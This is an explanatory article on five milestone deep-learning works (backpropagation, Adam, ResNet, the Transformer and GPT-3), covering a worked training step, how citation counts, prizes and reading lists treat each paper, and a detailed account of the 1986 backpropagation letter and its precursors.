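# The milestone papers of modern deep learning: backpropagation, residual networks, Adam, the Transformer and GPT-3

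## What happens when a neural network is trained?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers. A training program sets these numbers automatically. It starts them at random values, runs the function on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap. It repeats this cycle, often many thousands of times. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses networks with many successive stages of computation, and it is the basis of today's chatbots, translation systems and image generators.

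Histories of deep learning often group five papers together, though there is no agreed list and others include only some of them. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation widely known as a method for computing how every number in a network affects its error. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) proposed a rule for using that information to adjust the numbers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) added shortcuts that made very deep networks easier to train. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3 and showed how much such a model could do at a much larger size.

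| Year | Contribution | Authors | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Backpropagation | Rumelhart and colleagues | University of California, San Diego; Carnegie-Mellon University |
| 2014 | Adam | Kingma and Ba | University of Amsterdam; University of Toronto |
| 2015 | Residual networks (ResNet) | He and colleagues | Microsoft Research |
| 2017 | Transformer | Vaswani and colleagues | Google Brain; Google Research; University of Toronto |
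| 2020 | GPT-3 | Brown and colleagues | OpenAI |

The years are those of first release. Later versions of the Adam paper also list OpenAI, which did not exist in 2014.

### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function called the activation function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero. Suppose a unit using ReLU has inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a bias of 1. The sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the output is 0. If the first input were 6, the sum and the output would both be 1. ReLU is nonlinear, which matters because a chain of purely linear steps, however long, is equivalent to a single linear step.

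A layer is a group of units that process the same inputs in parallel. A layer of 64 units that receives 16 numbers has 16 × 64 = 1,024 weights. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The loss is a single number for how wrong the outputs are. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the squared difference between the actual and the desired output, so an output of 0.8 where the right answer is 1 adds 0.02. The gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each parameter, that give the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. In *microgpt*, a guide to a 200-line program that trains a very small language model, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy works through an example in which the loss is ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. Raising a by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.004, and raising b by 0.001 raises it by 0.002, so the gradient is (4, 2).

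Gradient descent subtracts from each parameter its derivative times a small step size, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, a derivative of 4 means subtracting 0.4. Computing the exact gradient over all the examples is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small sample called a batch; He and colleagues used batches of 256 images. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous change to the new one, so that steps in a consistent direction build up. If the previous change was −0.4, the derivative is still 4 and the fraction is 0.9, the new change is −0.4 − 0.36 = −0.76. Momentum already appears in the 1986 letter. Any such rule, from plain SGD to Adam, is called an optimizer.

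Language models work on tokens, which are numbered pieces of text such as single letters, fragments of words or whole words. Before 2017 the usual network for text was the recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and passes a list of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. After the network reads the letters e, m and m, its state has to hold everything about them that helps predict the next letter. Each step also cannot start until the previous one has finished, and Vaswani and colleagues set out to remove this constraint.

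Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model is usually trained to predict the next token over a large body of text. Developers may then fine-tune the model, which means adapting it to a particular task with a smaller round of training. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Multiplying two numbers is one operation.

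### One training step, from text to new parameters

The program Karpathy describes trains on a list of about 32,000 first names and then produces new ones. It has only 4,192 parameters, so a reader can follow a single training step from beginning to end. Its design closely follows that of GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3.

Say the program draws the name "emma". It converts the name into six tokens, one for each letter and a boundary marker at each end. This gives it five predictions to make: e after the opening marker, m after e, and so on until the closing marker. For each token, the program looks up a row of 16 numbers in one table and a row of 16 for the token's position in a second table, then adds the two rows together.

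These numbers enter an attention block, the only place in the model where information moves between positions. Each position takes a weighted average of information from itself and the positions before it. At the second m, where the correct next letter is a, the average covers the opening marker, the e and both m's. Weights of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 would make the result depend mostly on the e, which is useful if the latest vowel is a clue to the next letter. The model computes the weights from its parameters and the text, and training shapes the parameters, so no programmer writes a rule about vowels.

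Next, a feed-forward block processes each position separately. Its first layer expands the 16 numbers to 64 and applies a ReLU, and its second layer reduces them back to 16. The block contains nearly half of the model's parameters.

The program adds each block's output to that block's input and passes on the sum. For example, an input of (1.0, −2.0) and an output of (0.1, 0.3) give (1.1, −1.7). This addition is called the residual connection, and He and colleagues write it as F(x) + x, where x is the input and F(x) is the block's output. This model has only one pair of blocks, while a large model repeats the pair dozens of times.

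A last layer turns the 16 numbers at each position into 27 scores, one for each letter of the alphabet and one for the marker. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. It is 0 if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is one half, and about 3.3 if all 27 options are equally likely. The program then averages the five losses.

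So far the calculation has run forward and changed no parameter. Backpropagation now goes through the same operations in reverse, from the loss back to the two tables at the start, multiplying rates of change along each path and adding them where paths meet. One backward pass yields all 4,192 derivatives. Kingma and Ba point out that computing the whole gradient takes the same order of computation as evaluating the function once. Estimating the derivatives by nudging one parameter at a time and rerunning the model would take 4,192 extra runs.

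Adam updates the parameters at the end of the step. Plain gradient descent would do this in one line of code, by subtracting a fixed multiple of each derivative from its parameter. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent derivatives and one of their squares, and uses them to give each parameter its own step size. The program then clears the gradient and draws the next name.

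Over 1,000 such steps, the loss in Karpathy's program falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37, which means the probability it typically assigns to the correct next token rises from 1 in 27 to roughly 1 in 11. This modest gain is enough for the program to generate names such as "kamon" and "karia".

GPT-3 was trained with this loop at very large scale. Brown and colleagues stacked 96 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, for a total of 175 billion parameters, about 42 million times as many as in the toy program. They ran the loop over 300 billion tokens in batches of up to 3.2 million, which took around 100,000 steps. To estimate the compute, they counted one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token in the forward pass, and about twice as many operations in the backward pass, for a total of six. Multiplying six by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens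 gives a little over 3 × 10²³ operations.

Karpathy says that beyond the 200 lines, "everything else is just efficiency". That is a fair description of the algorithm, but it leaves out a lot of work. Brown and colleagues had to filter 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes, and to split the model across many processors because the larger versions would otherwise have run out of memory.

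### Five works of different kinds

The five works contribute different kinds of things to this loop. Backpropagation is a way to compute gradients for any network made of differentiable operations. A residual connection is a way of connecting layers, and in the toy program it takes two lines of code that add lists of numbers. Adam is an update rule that would work equally well on gradients from some other source. The Transformer is a whole architecture that specifies which blocks the model contains and how they connect, but not which optimizer to use.

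Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 with almost the same architecture as GPT-2, changing only the attention pattern in alternate layers, but made it more than a hundred times larger. Their contribution was to show that a model of this size could perform many tasks from an instruction or a few examples in its prompt, with no further change to its parameters. They called this ability in-context learning.

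The later papers also use methods from the earlier ones. Vaswani and colleagues put a residual connection around every attention and feed-forward block, citing the 2015 paper, and trained the model with Adam. The GPT-3 team also used residual connections and Adam, and all of these networks were trained with backpropagation. However, He and colleagues trained their residual networks by SGD with momentum, a year after Adam appeared, so the success of those networks did not depend on Adam.

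These differences affect how an experimenter could test the importance of each work. They can replace Adam with SGD, or delete the residual additions, then retrain and compare the losses. GPT-3 can't be swapped out this way because the model is itself the result of an experiment. Removing backpropagation would leave almost nothing to compare at GPT-3's size, since the nudging method would need 175 billion runs of the model for a single step.

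### What is public about current models

The GPT-3 paper, published in 2020, gave the model's layer count, batch size and optimizer settings. The leading laboratories now publish much less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scored 13 companies on their disclosures. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for model information, a category that includes size and architecture. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average score across companies fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that training data and training compute were among the most opaque areas. The index also tightened several of its criteria in that edition, which may explain part of the drop.

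Documents from 2026 follow the same pattern. The system card, a technical document that Anthropic released with *Claude Fable 5*, describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. ApX's third-party directory entry, *Claude Fable 5*, lists the parameter count and architecture as undisclosed.

Claims about current practice therefore rest mainly on technical reports for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the parameters. These developers' disclosure is also incomplete, and Stanford CRFM placed Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in the bottom half of its ranking. Releasing the parameters reveals a model's architecture, which is needed to run it, but not the optimizer used to train it. So the evidence that open models still use residual connections and attention is firmer than the evidence that they still use Adam. For closed models, claims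 about any of the three are mostly inferences from open ones.

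## Which papers do citation counts, prizes and reading lists name?

Citation counts, prizes from conferences and academies, and reading lists for newcomers to the field are three ways to check the choice of these five papers. Only ResNet ranks at or near the top in all three. Each of the others is missing from at least one, often because of a rule about dates or places of publication that has little to do with the work's importance.

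### Citation counts

In April 2025 the journal *Nature* ranked the 25 most-cited scientific papers since 2000, from every field. Bela reported in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo* that the journal ranked the papers by their median citation count across five databases that record papers' reference lists. ResNet came first, with between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database. The highest count is almost two and a half times the lowest because the databases differ in which journals, conference proceedings and preprints (papers posted online without waiting for a journal or conference to accept them) they cover. *Nature* projected that ResNet could become the most-cited paper of all time by about 2030.

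The Transformer paper came seventh in the ranking, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the current wave of deep learning, came eighth, and the 2015 review article "Deep learning" came sixteenth. *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (2025), a blog post that picks out the AI papers in the ranking, lists five more. They are U-Net, a network for outlining structures in medical images; random forests, a method that combines many decision trees and involves no neural network; papers on two software packages, scikit-learn and lme4; and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

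Most of these nine are tools that other researchers can use. A biologist who sorts cell images with a ResNet will normally cite He and colleagues, even in a paper entirely about cells. This is how a paper on image recognition can have more citations than any paper reporting a discovery in medicine or physics since 2000. A citation count is therefore closer to a count of users than to a measure of originality.

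A second analysis for *Nature*, described in *Science's golden oldies* (Van Noorden, 2025), counted only citations from papers published in 2023. Three specialists in citation data ranked the cited works separately in three databases and took the median rank, so that one unusual database could not decide the result. ResNet was first again, with 19,826 to 33,339 citations that year, depending on the database. A set of global cancer statistics was second, and the Transformer was third, with 9,395 to 19,348 citations. The 1997 paper on the LSTM, the most widely used kind of recurrent network before the Transformer, was tenth, though one database found 12,355 citations to it and another only 2,394.

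The 1986 backpropagation letter is in neither ranking. It was too old for the first, which starts in 2000. The count of 2023 references had no such limit. Two physics papers from 1996 made its top ten and a statistics paper from 1981 made its top twenty, so age alone can't explain why the letter is missing from the top ten.

A remark by the physicist Kieron Burke, who co-wrote one of the two physics papers, suggests a better explanation. He told Van Noorden that he doubts many researchers read the original papers in his field. They cite them because several competing approximations exist and they have to specify which one they used. By the same reasoning, researchers would cite ResNet often, because it is one of many possible image networks. They would rarely cite backpropagation, because almost everyone who trains a neural network uses it and saying so tells readers nothing new.

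GPT-3 is absent from both rankings too. It had less time to collect citations than ResNet, but this can't be the whole reason, since the top ten for 2023 included two papers from 2021, the cancer statistics and a set of guidelines for reporting systematic reviews. Other researchers probably had less to reuse from GPT-3. OpenAI did not release the model's parameters, and the architecture was hardly new, so a team building a new language model had more reason to cite the Transformer paper. GPT-3 does rank first in Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2020 Paper* (2026), which covers the conference where it appeared, but a commercial ranking of one conference is weak evidence about the whole field.

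The blog post on *Nature*'s ranking puts Adam outside the top 25, in a separate group of "also highly-cited" works with BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, and two papers on image recognition. Patchy database coverage may have kept it out of the top 25. Adam came out as a preprint and then at a conference that publishes no journal, so a database that skips either version, or treats the two as separate works, will undercount its citations. ResNet also began as a preprint, but it then appeared in conference proceedings published by the IEEE, a large engineering society whose publications the databases cover well.

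Citation counts also reflect what authors leave out of their reference lists. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the LSTM paper, complained to Van Noorden that some of the most famous papers in AI failed to cite the original work.

### Prizes

Most prizes for older machine-learning papers are test-of-time awards, which conferences give to papers they accepted about ten years earlier. Adam won one in 2025 from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose chairs reviewed the papers from its 2015 meeting and picked two (ICLR, 2025). They described Adam as "the default optimizer for countless state-of-the-art models", in areas from computer vision to reinforcement learning. The runner-up was a translation paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio that introduced a form of attention, which the chairs called a foundation for Transformers and large language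 models. This is a rare case of a committee comparing one of the five works directly with a strong rival.

ResNet won the equivalent prize in computer vision a year later. The Longuet-Higgins Prize goes to papers presented ten years earlier at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). The IEEE Computer Society (2026) announced one other winner from 2016, YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a method for finding objects in images in real time.

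The Transformer has not yet been eligible for a prize of this kind. It appeared at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which considered papers from 2015 for its 2025 award (NeurIPS, 2025). If NeurIPS keeps to this schedule, the Transformer will first be eligible in 2027 and GPT-3 in 2030. The 1986 backpropagation letter appeared in *Nature*, so none of these conferences can honour it. Some awards cover older papers. The Association for Computational Linguistics considers papers from 25 years ago as well as ten, but the awards that ACL (2026) announced went back only to 2001.

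GPT-3 was one of three papers to win a best-paper award at NeurIPS in 2020. A committee chooses the winners before anyone can know how long a work will last. According to NeurIPS (2020), the five committee members started with the 30 submissions that had the highest review scores. Two members read each paper, and the committee cut the list to nine, which all five then read and ranked. Their criteria included whether a paper had the potential to endure, whether it was creative and unexpected, and whether it avoided overclaiming. The committee called GPT-3's in-context learning "a very surprising result" and expected the paper to withstand the test of time. This is good evidence that experts saw GPT-3 as important within months of its release, and that its reputation does not rest only on the later success of ChatGPT.

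Many of the other test-of-time winners from 2024 to 2026 come from areas that the five papers barely touch, such as generating images and other data. ICLR (2024) gave its first such award to the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a short code and can produce new examples from new codes. Diederik Kingma is first author of both that paper and Adam. NeurIPS (2024) honoured generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The GAN paper had more than 85,000 citations at the time. ICLR (2026) chose DCGAN, an early GAN that produced varied and realistic pictures.

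Two more winning papers are about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. ICLR's other winner in 2026 was DDPG, which made it possible to learn continuous movements, such as those of a robot, directly from sensor data. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) chose A3C, a method that runs many learners in parallel. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, credited the paper with pioneering an approach that now contributes to the later stages of training language models.

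The remaining winners are closer to the five. DeCAF won the award at ICML in 2024, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024). It tested whether the features a network learns on one set of images are useful for other recognition tasks. The 2025 winner was batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training. The abstract in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025) describes an image classifier that reached the same accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. Batch normalization is a general-purpose training method, like Adam, and He and colleagues used it throughout their residual networks, so leaving it out of the usual five is hard to justify based on prizes. NeurIPS gave a second award in 2024 to sequence-to-sequence learning, a way to translate sentences with LSTMs. Its 2025 award went to Faster R-CNN,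 an object detector by a team that included three of the four ResNet authors.

A paper can win a test-of-time award even if people no longer use its method. ICLR acknowledged that image generation has moved from GANs to other techniques and honoured DCGAN as a step in establishing the field. The chairs stressed that Adam, by contrast, had become the default optimizer.

These awards also depend partly on citation counts. For its 2020 test-of-time award, NeurIPS shortlisted the 12 most-cited papers from its 2009 to 2011 meetings, then asked 64 senior members of the programme committee to vote. ICML's organisers built their 2026 shortlist of eight from citations and scholarly reputation before consulting specialists. A paper that does well on both measures has therefore not passed two fully separate tests. More importantly, each committee compares papers from a single conference and usually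 a single year, so Adam, ResNet and the Transformer have never competed with one another for these awards.

Two of the best-known prizes in science have gone to people in this field for work over many years. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) praises "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing, and it names no paper. DFKI's *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award* (2019), which reproduces the longer announcement, lists backpropagation first among Hinton's technical accomplishments. Engadget's *Turing Award winners include AI giants from Facebook and Google* (2019) also gave backpropagation as its example of Hinton's work. This is the clearest recognition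 of the 1986 research by any major prize, although Hinton's co-authors, David Rumelhart, who had died in 2011, and Ronald Williams, did not share it.

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics is weaker evidence for the 1986 letter than it may appear, because it recognised Hinton for an invention other than backpropagation. He shared the prize with John Hopfield "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). The academy credited Hinton with a method that can find properties in data on its own. Neuroscience News' *Pioneers in Neural Networks Win 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) identifies this method as the Boltzmann machine, a different kind of network that Hinton developed from Hopfield's work. This network learns which patterns are typical of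 its training examples.

### Reading lists

People who write reading lists can ignore when and where a paper was published, and they choose papers for what a newcomer will learn from them. The Bau Lab, David Bau's research group at Northeastern University, keeps an annotated list of about fifty "greatest hits" that runs from 1943 to 2025. It presents most of the papers as answers to questions, such as "How can a deep network learn?" for the 1986 backpropagation letter and "What learning rate should be used?" for Adam. The list also includes experiments on the eyes of frogs and on single neurons in human patients, which would be unlikely to win a machine-learning prize but help to explain where the ideas came from.

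Four of the five works have their own entries. The exception is GPT-3, which is mentioned in the notes on GPT-2 and on the 2020 scaling-laws paper, in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted formulas relating a language model's loss to its size, data and compute. The note on the scaling-laws paper calls GPT-3 "the bet placed on those curves". On this view, GPT-3 confirmed an idea stated mainly in the scaling-laws paper, which came out the same year and had several of the same authors.

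WildML's *Deep Learning ideas that have stood the test of time*, a 2020 blog post by the engineer Denny Britz, is shorter and more practical. Britz wanted techniques that a beginner could implement, and limited the main entries to research with open-source code that is known to work. The list starts in 2012, which excludes the 1986 letter. Adam, ResNet and the Transformer each have an entry. Britz valued Adam partly because it let groups without the money to tune SGD carefully get good results. GPT-3, then only months old, appears in a closing entry about large language models, where Britz noted its "unexpectedly good generalization abilities despite its simple training objective and standard architecture". Unlike the earlier entries, this one lists no papers or code to study. Britz also warned that some choices were arbitrary and that the list leaned towards familiar fields.

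The table sets the two lists beside the citation rankings and prizes.

| Work | *Nature*'s top 25 since 2000 | Top ten references in 2023 | Main prize | Bau Lab list | WildML list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (1986) | Too old | No | Turing Award 2018 (to Hinton, with others) | Own entry | Too old |
| Adam | No | No | ICLR Test of Time 2025 | Own entry | Own entry |
| ResNet | 1st | 1st | Longuet-Higgins Prize 2026 | Own entry | Own entry |
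| Transformer | 7th | 3rd | Not yet eligible for a test-of-time award | Own entry | Own entry |
| GPT-3 | No | No | NeurIPS best paper 2020 | In notes on other papers | In the closing entry |

None of these rankings, prizes or lists singles out exactly these five works. The two reading lists have nine main entries in common, which is more overlap than the table shows. The nine include Adam, ResNet and the Transformer, but not GPT-3 or the 1986 letter on backpropagation. The other six are AlexNet, DeepMind's 2013 paper on a program that learned to play Atari games, sequence-to-sequence learning, the attention paper by Bahdanau and colleagues, GANs and BERT.

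## What did the 1986 backpropagation paper contribute?

In October 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues published a letter of less than four pages in *Nature* explaining how to train a network that has layers between its input and its output. The letter describes two small networks that learned useful features in those layers. Control engineers had published close relatives of the method from 1960 on, and a Finnish student had described it in general form in 1970. Its ability to produce useful features was much less widely known, and the letter is known mainly for demonstrating it.

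### Hidden units have no target

Hidden units sit between a network's input and output units. Training examples give the correct value for each output unit, so one subtraction gives its error, but they give no correct values for hidden units. A training method therefore has to work out what each hidden unit should respond to. Perceptron designers in the 1950s and 1960s avoided this problem by fixing the connections into the middle layer by hand and training only the connections out of it.

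In a longer book chapter from the same year, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used the exclusive-or problem to show why a middle layer matters. The output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and switches on above a threshold can't do this. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so its threshold can't be negative. If each input alone is enough to pass the threshold, both together will pass it too, and the unit will wrongly switch on.

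One hidden unit solves the problem. In the chapter's example, this unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1. It then sends −2 to the output unit, which also receives the two inputs directly and has a threshold of 0.5. With inputs of 1 and 0, the output unit receives 1 and switches on. With two 1s, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

The authors chose these weights by hand, but learning them was harder. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had pointed out in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that a simple learning rule was guaranteed to work for networks without hidden units, but that no equally powerful rule existed for networks that had hidden units.

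Part of the trouble was the units. Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that early researchers such as Frank Rosenblatt and Bernard Widrow used a step function, whose output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. A small change in a weight usually has no effect on such a unit's output, so the derivative is zero and doesn't show which way to change the weight. Rumelhart and colleagues instead used the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and always has some slope.

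### The backward pass

In the letter's notation, xⱼ is the total input to unit j, yⱼ is its output, and wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j. The forward pass starts at the input layer and computes, for each unit in turn:

xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ wⱼᵢ

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

For a single training case in which the desired outputs are dⱼ, the error is E = ½ Σⱼ (yⱼ − dⱼ)². The backward pass starts from this error. Differentiating it gives the rate at which the error changes with each output:

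∂E/∂yⱼ = yⱼ − dⱼ

The slope of the logistic function is yⱼ(1 − yⱼ), which takes almost no work to compute because the forward pass has already found yⱼ. By the chain rule of calculus, the rate for the unit's total input is:

∂E/∂xⱼ = ∂E/∂yⱼ × yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

The total input is a sum of terms yᵢ wⱼᵢ, so raising one weight by a small amount changes the total by yᵢ times that amount. This gives the derivative for the weight:

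∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂xⱼ × yᵢ

Raising the output of hidden unit i also changes the total input of every unit that it feeds, in proportion to the connecting weight. Adding up these effects gives:

∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ ∂E/∂xⱼ × wⱼᵢ

The last equation gives the program a derivative for a hidden unit, which has no target output. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two other units through weights of 1 and −2, and the derivatives for those units' total inputs are −0.5 and 0.1. The derivative for the hidden unit's output is (−0.5 × 1) + (0.1 × −2) = −0.7, so a slightly higher output would reduce the error. The program can now treat the hidden unit as it treated the output units, find the derivatives for the weights leading into it, and move down to the next layer.

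A network with two weights is enough to show the whole procedure. Let the output be y = w₂ · s(w₁ · x), where s is the logistic function, and start with x = 1, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 and a target of 1. (To keep the arithmetic short, the output unit applies no logistic function of its own.)

The hidden unit's output is s(0) = 0.5, so y is also 0.5 and the error is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. Going backward, the derivative for y is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Multiplying it by the hidden unit's output gives the derivative for w₂, which is −0.25. Multiplying −0.5 by w₂ gives the derivative for the hidden unit's output, which is −0.5. The slope of the logistic function at this point is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, so the derivative for the hidden unit's total input is −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125. Since x is 1, the derivative for w₁ is also −0.125.

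Both derivatives are negative, so both weights should rise. With a learning rate of 1, w₂ becomes 1.25 and w₁ becomes 0.125. The hidden unit now outputs about 0.531, the network outputs about 0.664, and the error falls from 0.125 to about 0.056. If only w₂ had changed, the error would have fallen to about 0.070, so part of the reduction came from adjusting the hidden unit.

Rumelhart and colleagues began training with small random weights. If two hidden units started with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they would always have the same derivatives, and training could never make them different.

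The slope of the logistic function is largest when a unit's output is 0.5, so weights change most for units that are not yet firmly on or off. Rumelhart and colleagues believed this helped keep learning stable. But the slope never exceeds 0.25, and because backpropagation multiplies the slopes from successive layers, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing in a very deep network.

### Why one backward pass is enough

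Nudging the weights one at a time gives nearly the same derivatives, but requires rerunning the network for each weight. In the example above, raising w₁ from 0 to 0.01 lowers the error from 0.125 to about 0.12375, a rate of about −0.125.

Backpropagation avoids the reruns by sharing calculations between weights. In a network with five hidden layers of ten units each and a single output, a unit in the first hidden layer can affect the output along 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 paths, and each extra layer of ten units would multiply that number by ten. But only 410 connections lie between the first hidden layer and the output. The backward pass goes through each connection once, because the derivative it stores at a unit already sums every path from there to the output.

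Mathematicians call the general technique the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, Griewank (2012) quotes a 1982 remark by the optimization specialist Philip Wolfe that computing a function together with its gradient usually takes 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. Many people had assumed that the ratio was about n + 1 for a function of n variables. For calculations built from additions and multiplications, Griewank gives a limit of three times as many multiplications, however many variables there are.

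The method needs this little computation only when there is a single number to differentiate. A program that needs the derivatives of 100 separate outputs may require up to 100 times as much computation, which is one reason it is so useful to reduce a network's performance to a single loss. The method also uses a lot of memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass in reverse order, so the program has to store them or recompute some of them. Griewank notes that researchers had already described compromises between storing and recomputing in the early 1970s.

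### The two experiments

The first task in the paper was to tell whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its centre, as 100001 is and 110001 is not. A single input provides no evidence about symmetry, so a network that only adds up its inputs can't solve the task. Rumelhart and colleagues gave their network two hidden units and random starting weights between −0.3 and 0.3. They showed it all 64 possible patterns 1,425 times and adjusted the weights after each sweep.

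After training, the weights into one hidden unit were, from left to right, 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Weights in mirror-image positions cancel, so every symmetrical pattern adds up to 0 and a negative bias keeps the unit off. The sizes are close to a ratio of 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical pattern adds up to 0. The other hidden unit had almost the same weights with the signs reversed. For 110001, the first unit receives −3.6 and the second receives 3.6, so the second switches on and suppresses the output.

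This experiment shows that gradient descent could find a feature that nobody had designed. It provides no evidence that the network could handle new patterns, because the training set contained every possible pattern.

The second experiment tested new cases as well. It used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each and the same structure. The trees yielded 104 facts, each made up of a person, a relationship and a second person, such as Colin, aunt and the name of one of his aunts. The network received the first two items and had to produce the third. Each of the 24 people and 12 relationships had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that two people were related, or even that they were both Italian.

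The input units for people fed six hidden units, and those for relationships fed another six. A central layer of 12 units combined the two groups and fed another layer of six units, which fed 24 output units, one for each possible answer. The authors trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 sweeps and held back the other four.

After training, the network got all four of the missing facts right. Guessing among 24 people would almost never produce that result, but four cases are too few to estimate how often the network would make mistakes on a larger test.

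The weights are stronger evidence. Of the six hidden units that received the person's identity, one distinguished English people from Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and a third the branch of the family. Most of the others ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar codes. What the network learned about one family could therefore help it with the other.

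The six weights leading out of a person's input unit form a short list of numbers that represents that person. Current language models have the same kind of list for every token, like the rows of 16 numbers in Karpathy's program. Hinton emphasised this part of the work in an interview with the University of Edinburgh, where he described his role as helping to introduce backpropagation and "showing that it learned good representations for words".

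The letter also extends the method to recurrent networks by treating each time step as a separate layer, with the same weights in every layer. The method stores the outputs from each step, averages the derivatives for each shared weight, and changes all copies of that weight together.

### What the authors and their critics doubted

Gradient descent moves downhill, so it can end in a local minimum, a point where every small change makes the error worse even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues called this the method's "most obvious drawback". In their experience, it rarely caused serious trouble, and did so only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. They suggested that adding a few connections gives the weights more directions to move in, and so a way out of a local minimum.

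The book chapter describes the efficient calculation of derivatives as its main theoretical contribution, and the finding that local minima did not matter in a wide variety of tasks as its main empirical one. The finding was unproven, and the tasks were small.

The authors also wrote that the procedure "is not a plausible model of learning in brains", but they hoped its success would encourage others to look for more realistic ways to do gradient descent.

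Minsky told Olazaran that backpropagation typically took 100,000 repetitions and could not learn anything difficult. Papert complained in 1988 that the published examples were toy-sized and that no theory showed the results would hold for larger networks. Papert's objection was reasonable at the time, but experiments have since shown that backpropagation works in much larger networks. The family-tree network had 576 weights, not counting biases, and GPT-3 has about 300 million times as many parameters.

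### Earlier inventors

The calculation has a long history outside neural networks. Control theory deals with problems such as steering a vehicle through a series of stages to reach a goal. To improve the plan, an engineer needs to know how each early decision affects the final result, and working backward from the end is an efficient way to calculate this. Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) describes a 1960 method by Henry Kelley as a precursor of backpropagation, and cites work from the early 1960s by Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus. These methods passed derivatives back from each stage to the one just before it. They did not handle connections that skip stages, or save computation when most possible connections are missing.

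The resemblance to training a network is still close. *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) showed that joining all the training cases into one large network turns the learning problem into a standard optimal control problem. Yann LeCun made a similar point in 1988, writing that one could credit the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, among others, with discovering backpropagation.

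Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis. Computers round the result of each operation, and he wanted to know how much each small rounding error would affect the final answer. That effect is the derivative of the answer with respect to the operation's result, and his method found all of these derivatives in one backward sweep.

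Few people noticed Linnainmaa's work. He published some of the results in English only in 1976, and did not promote them as an efficient way to compute gradients. According to Griewank, the work drew little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. Griewank had just reinvented the method, in the summer of 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself.

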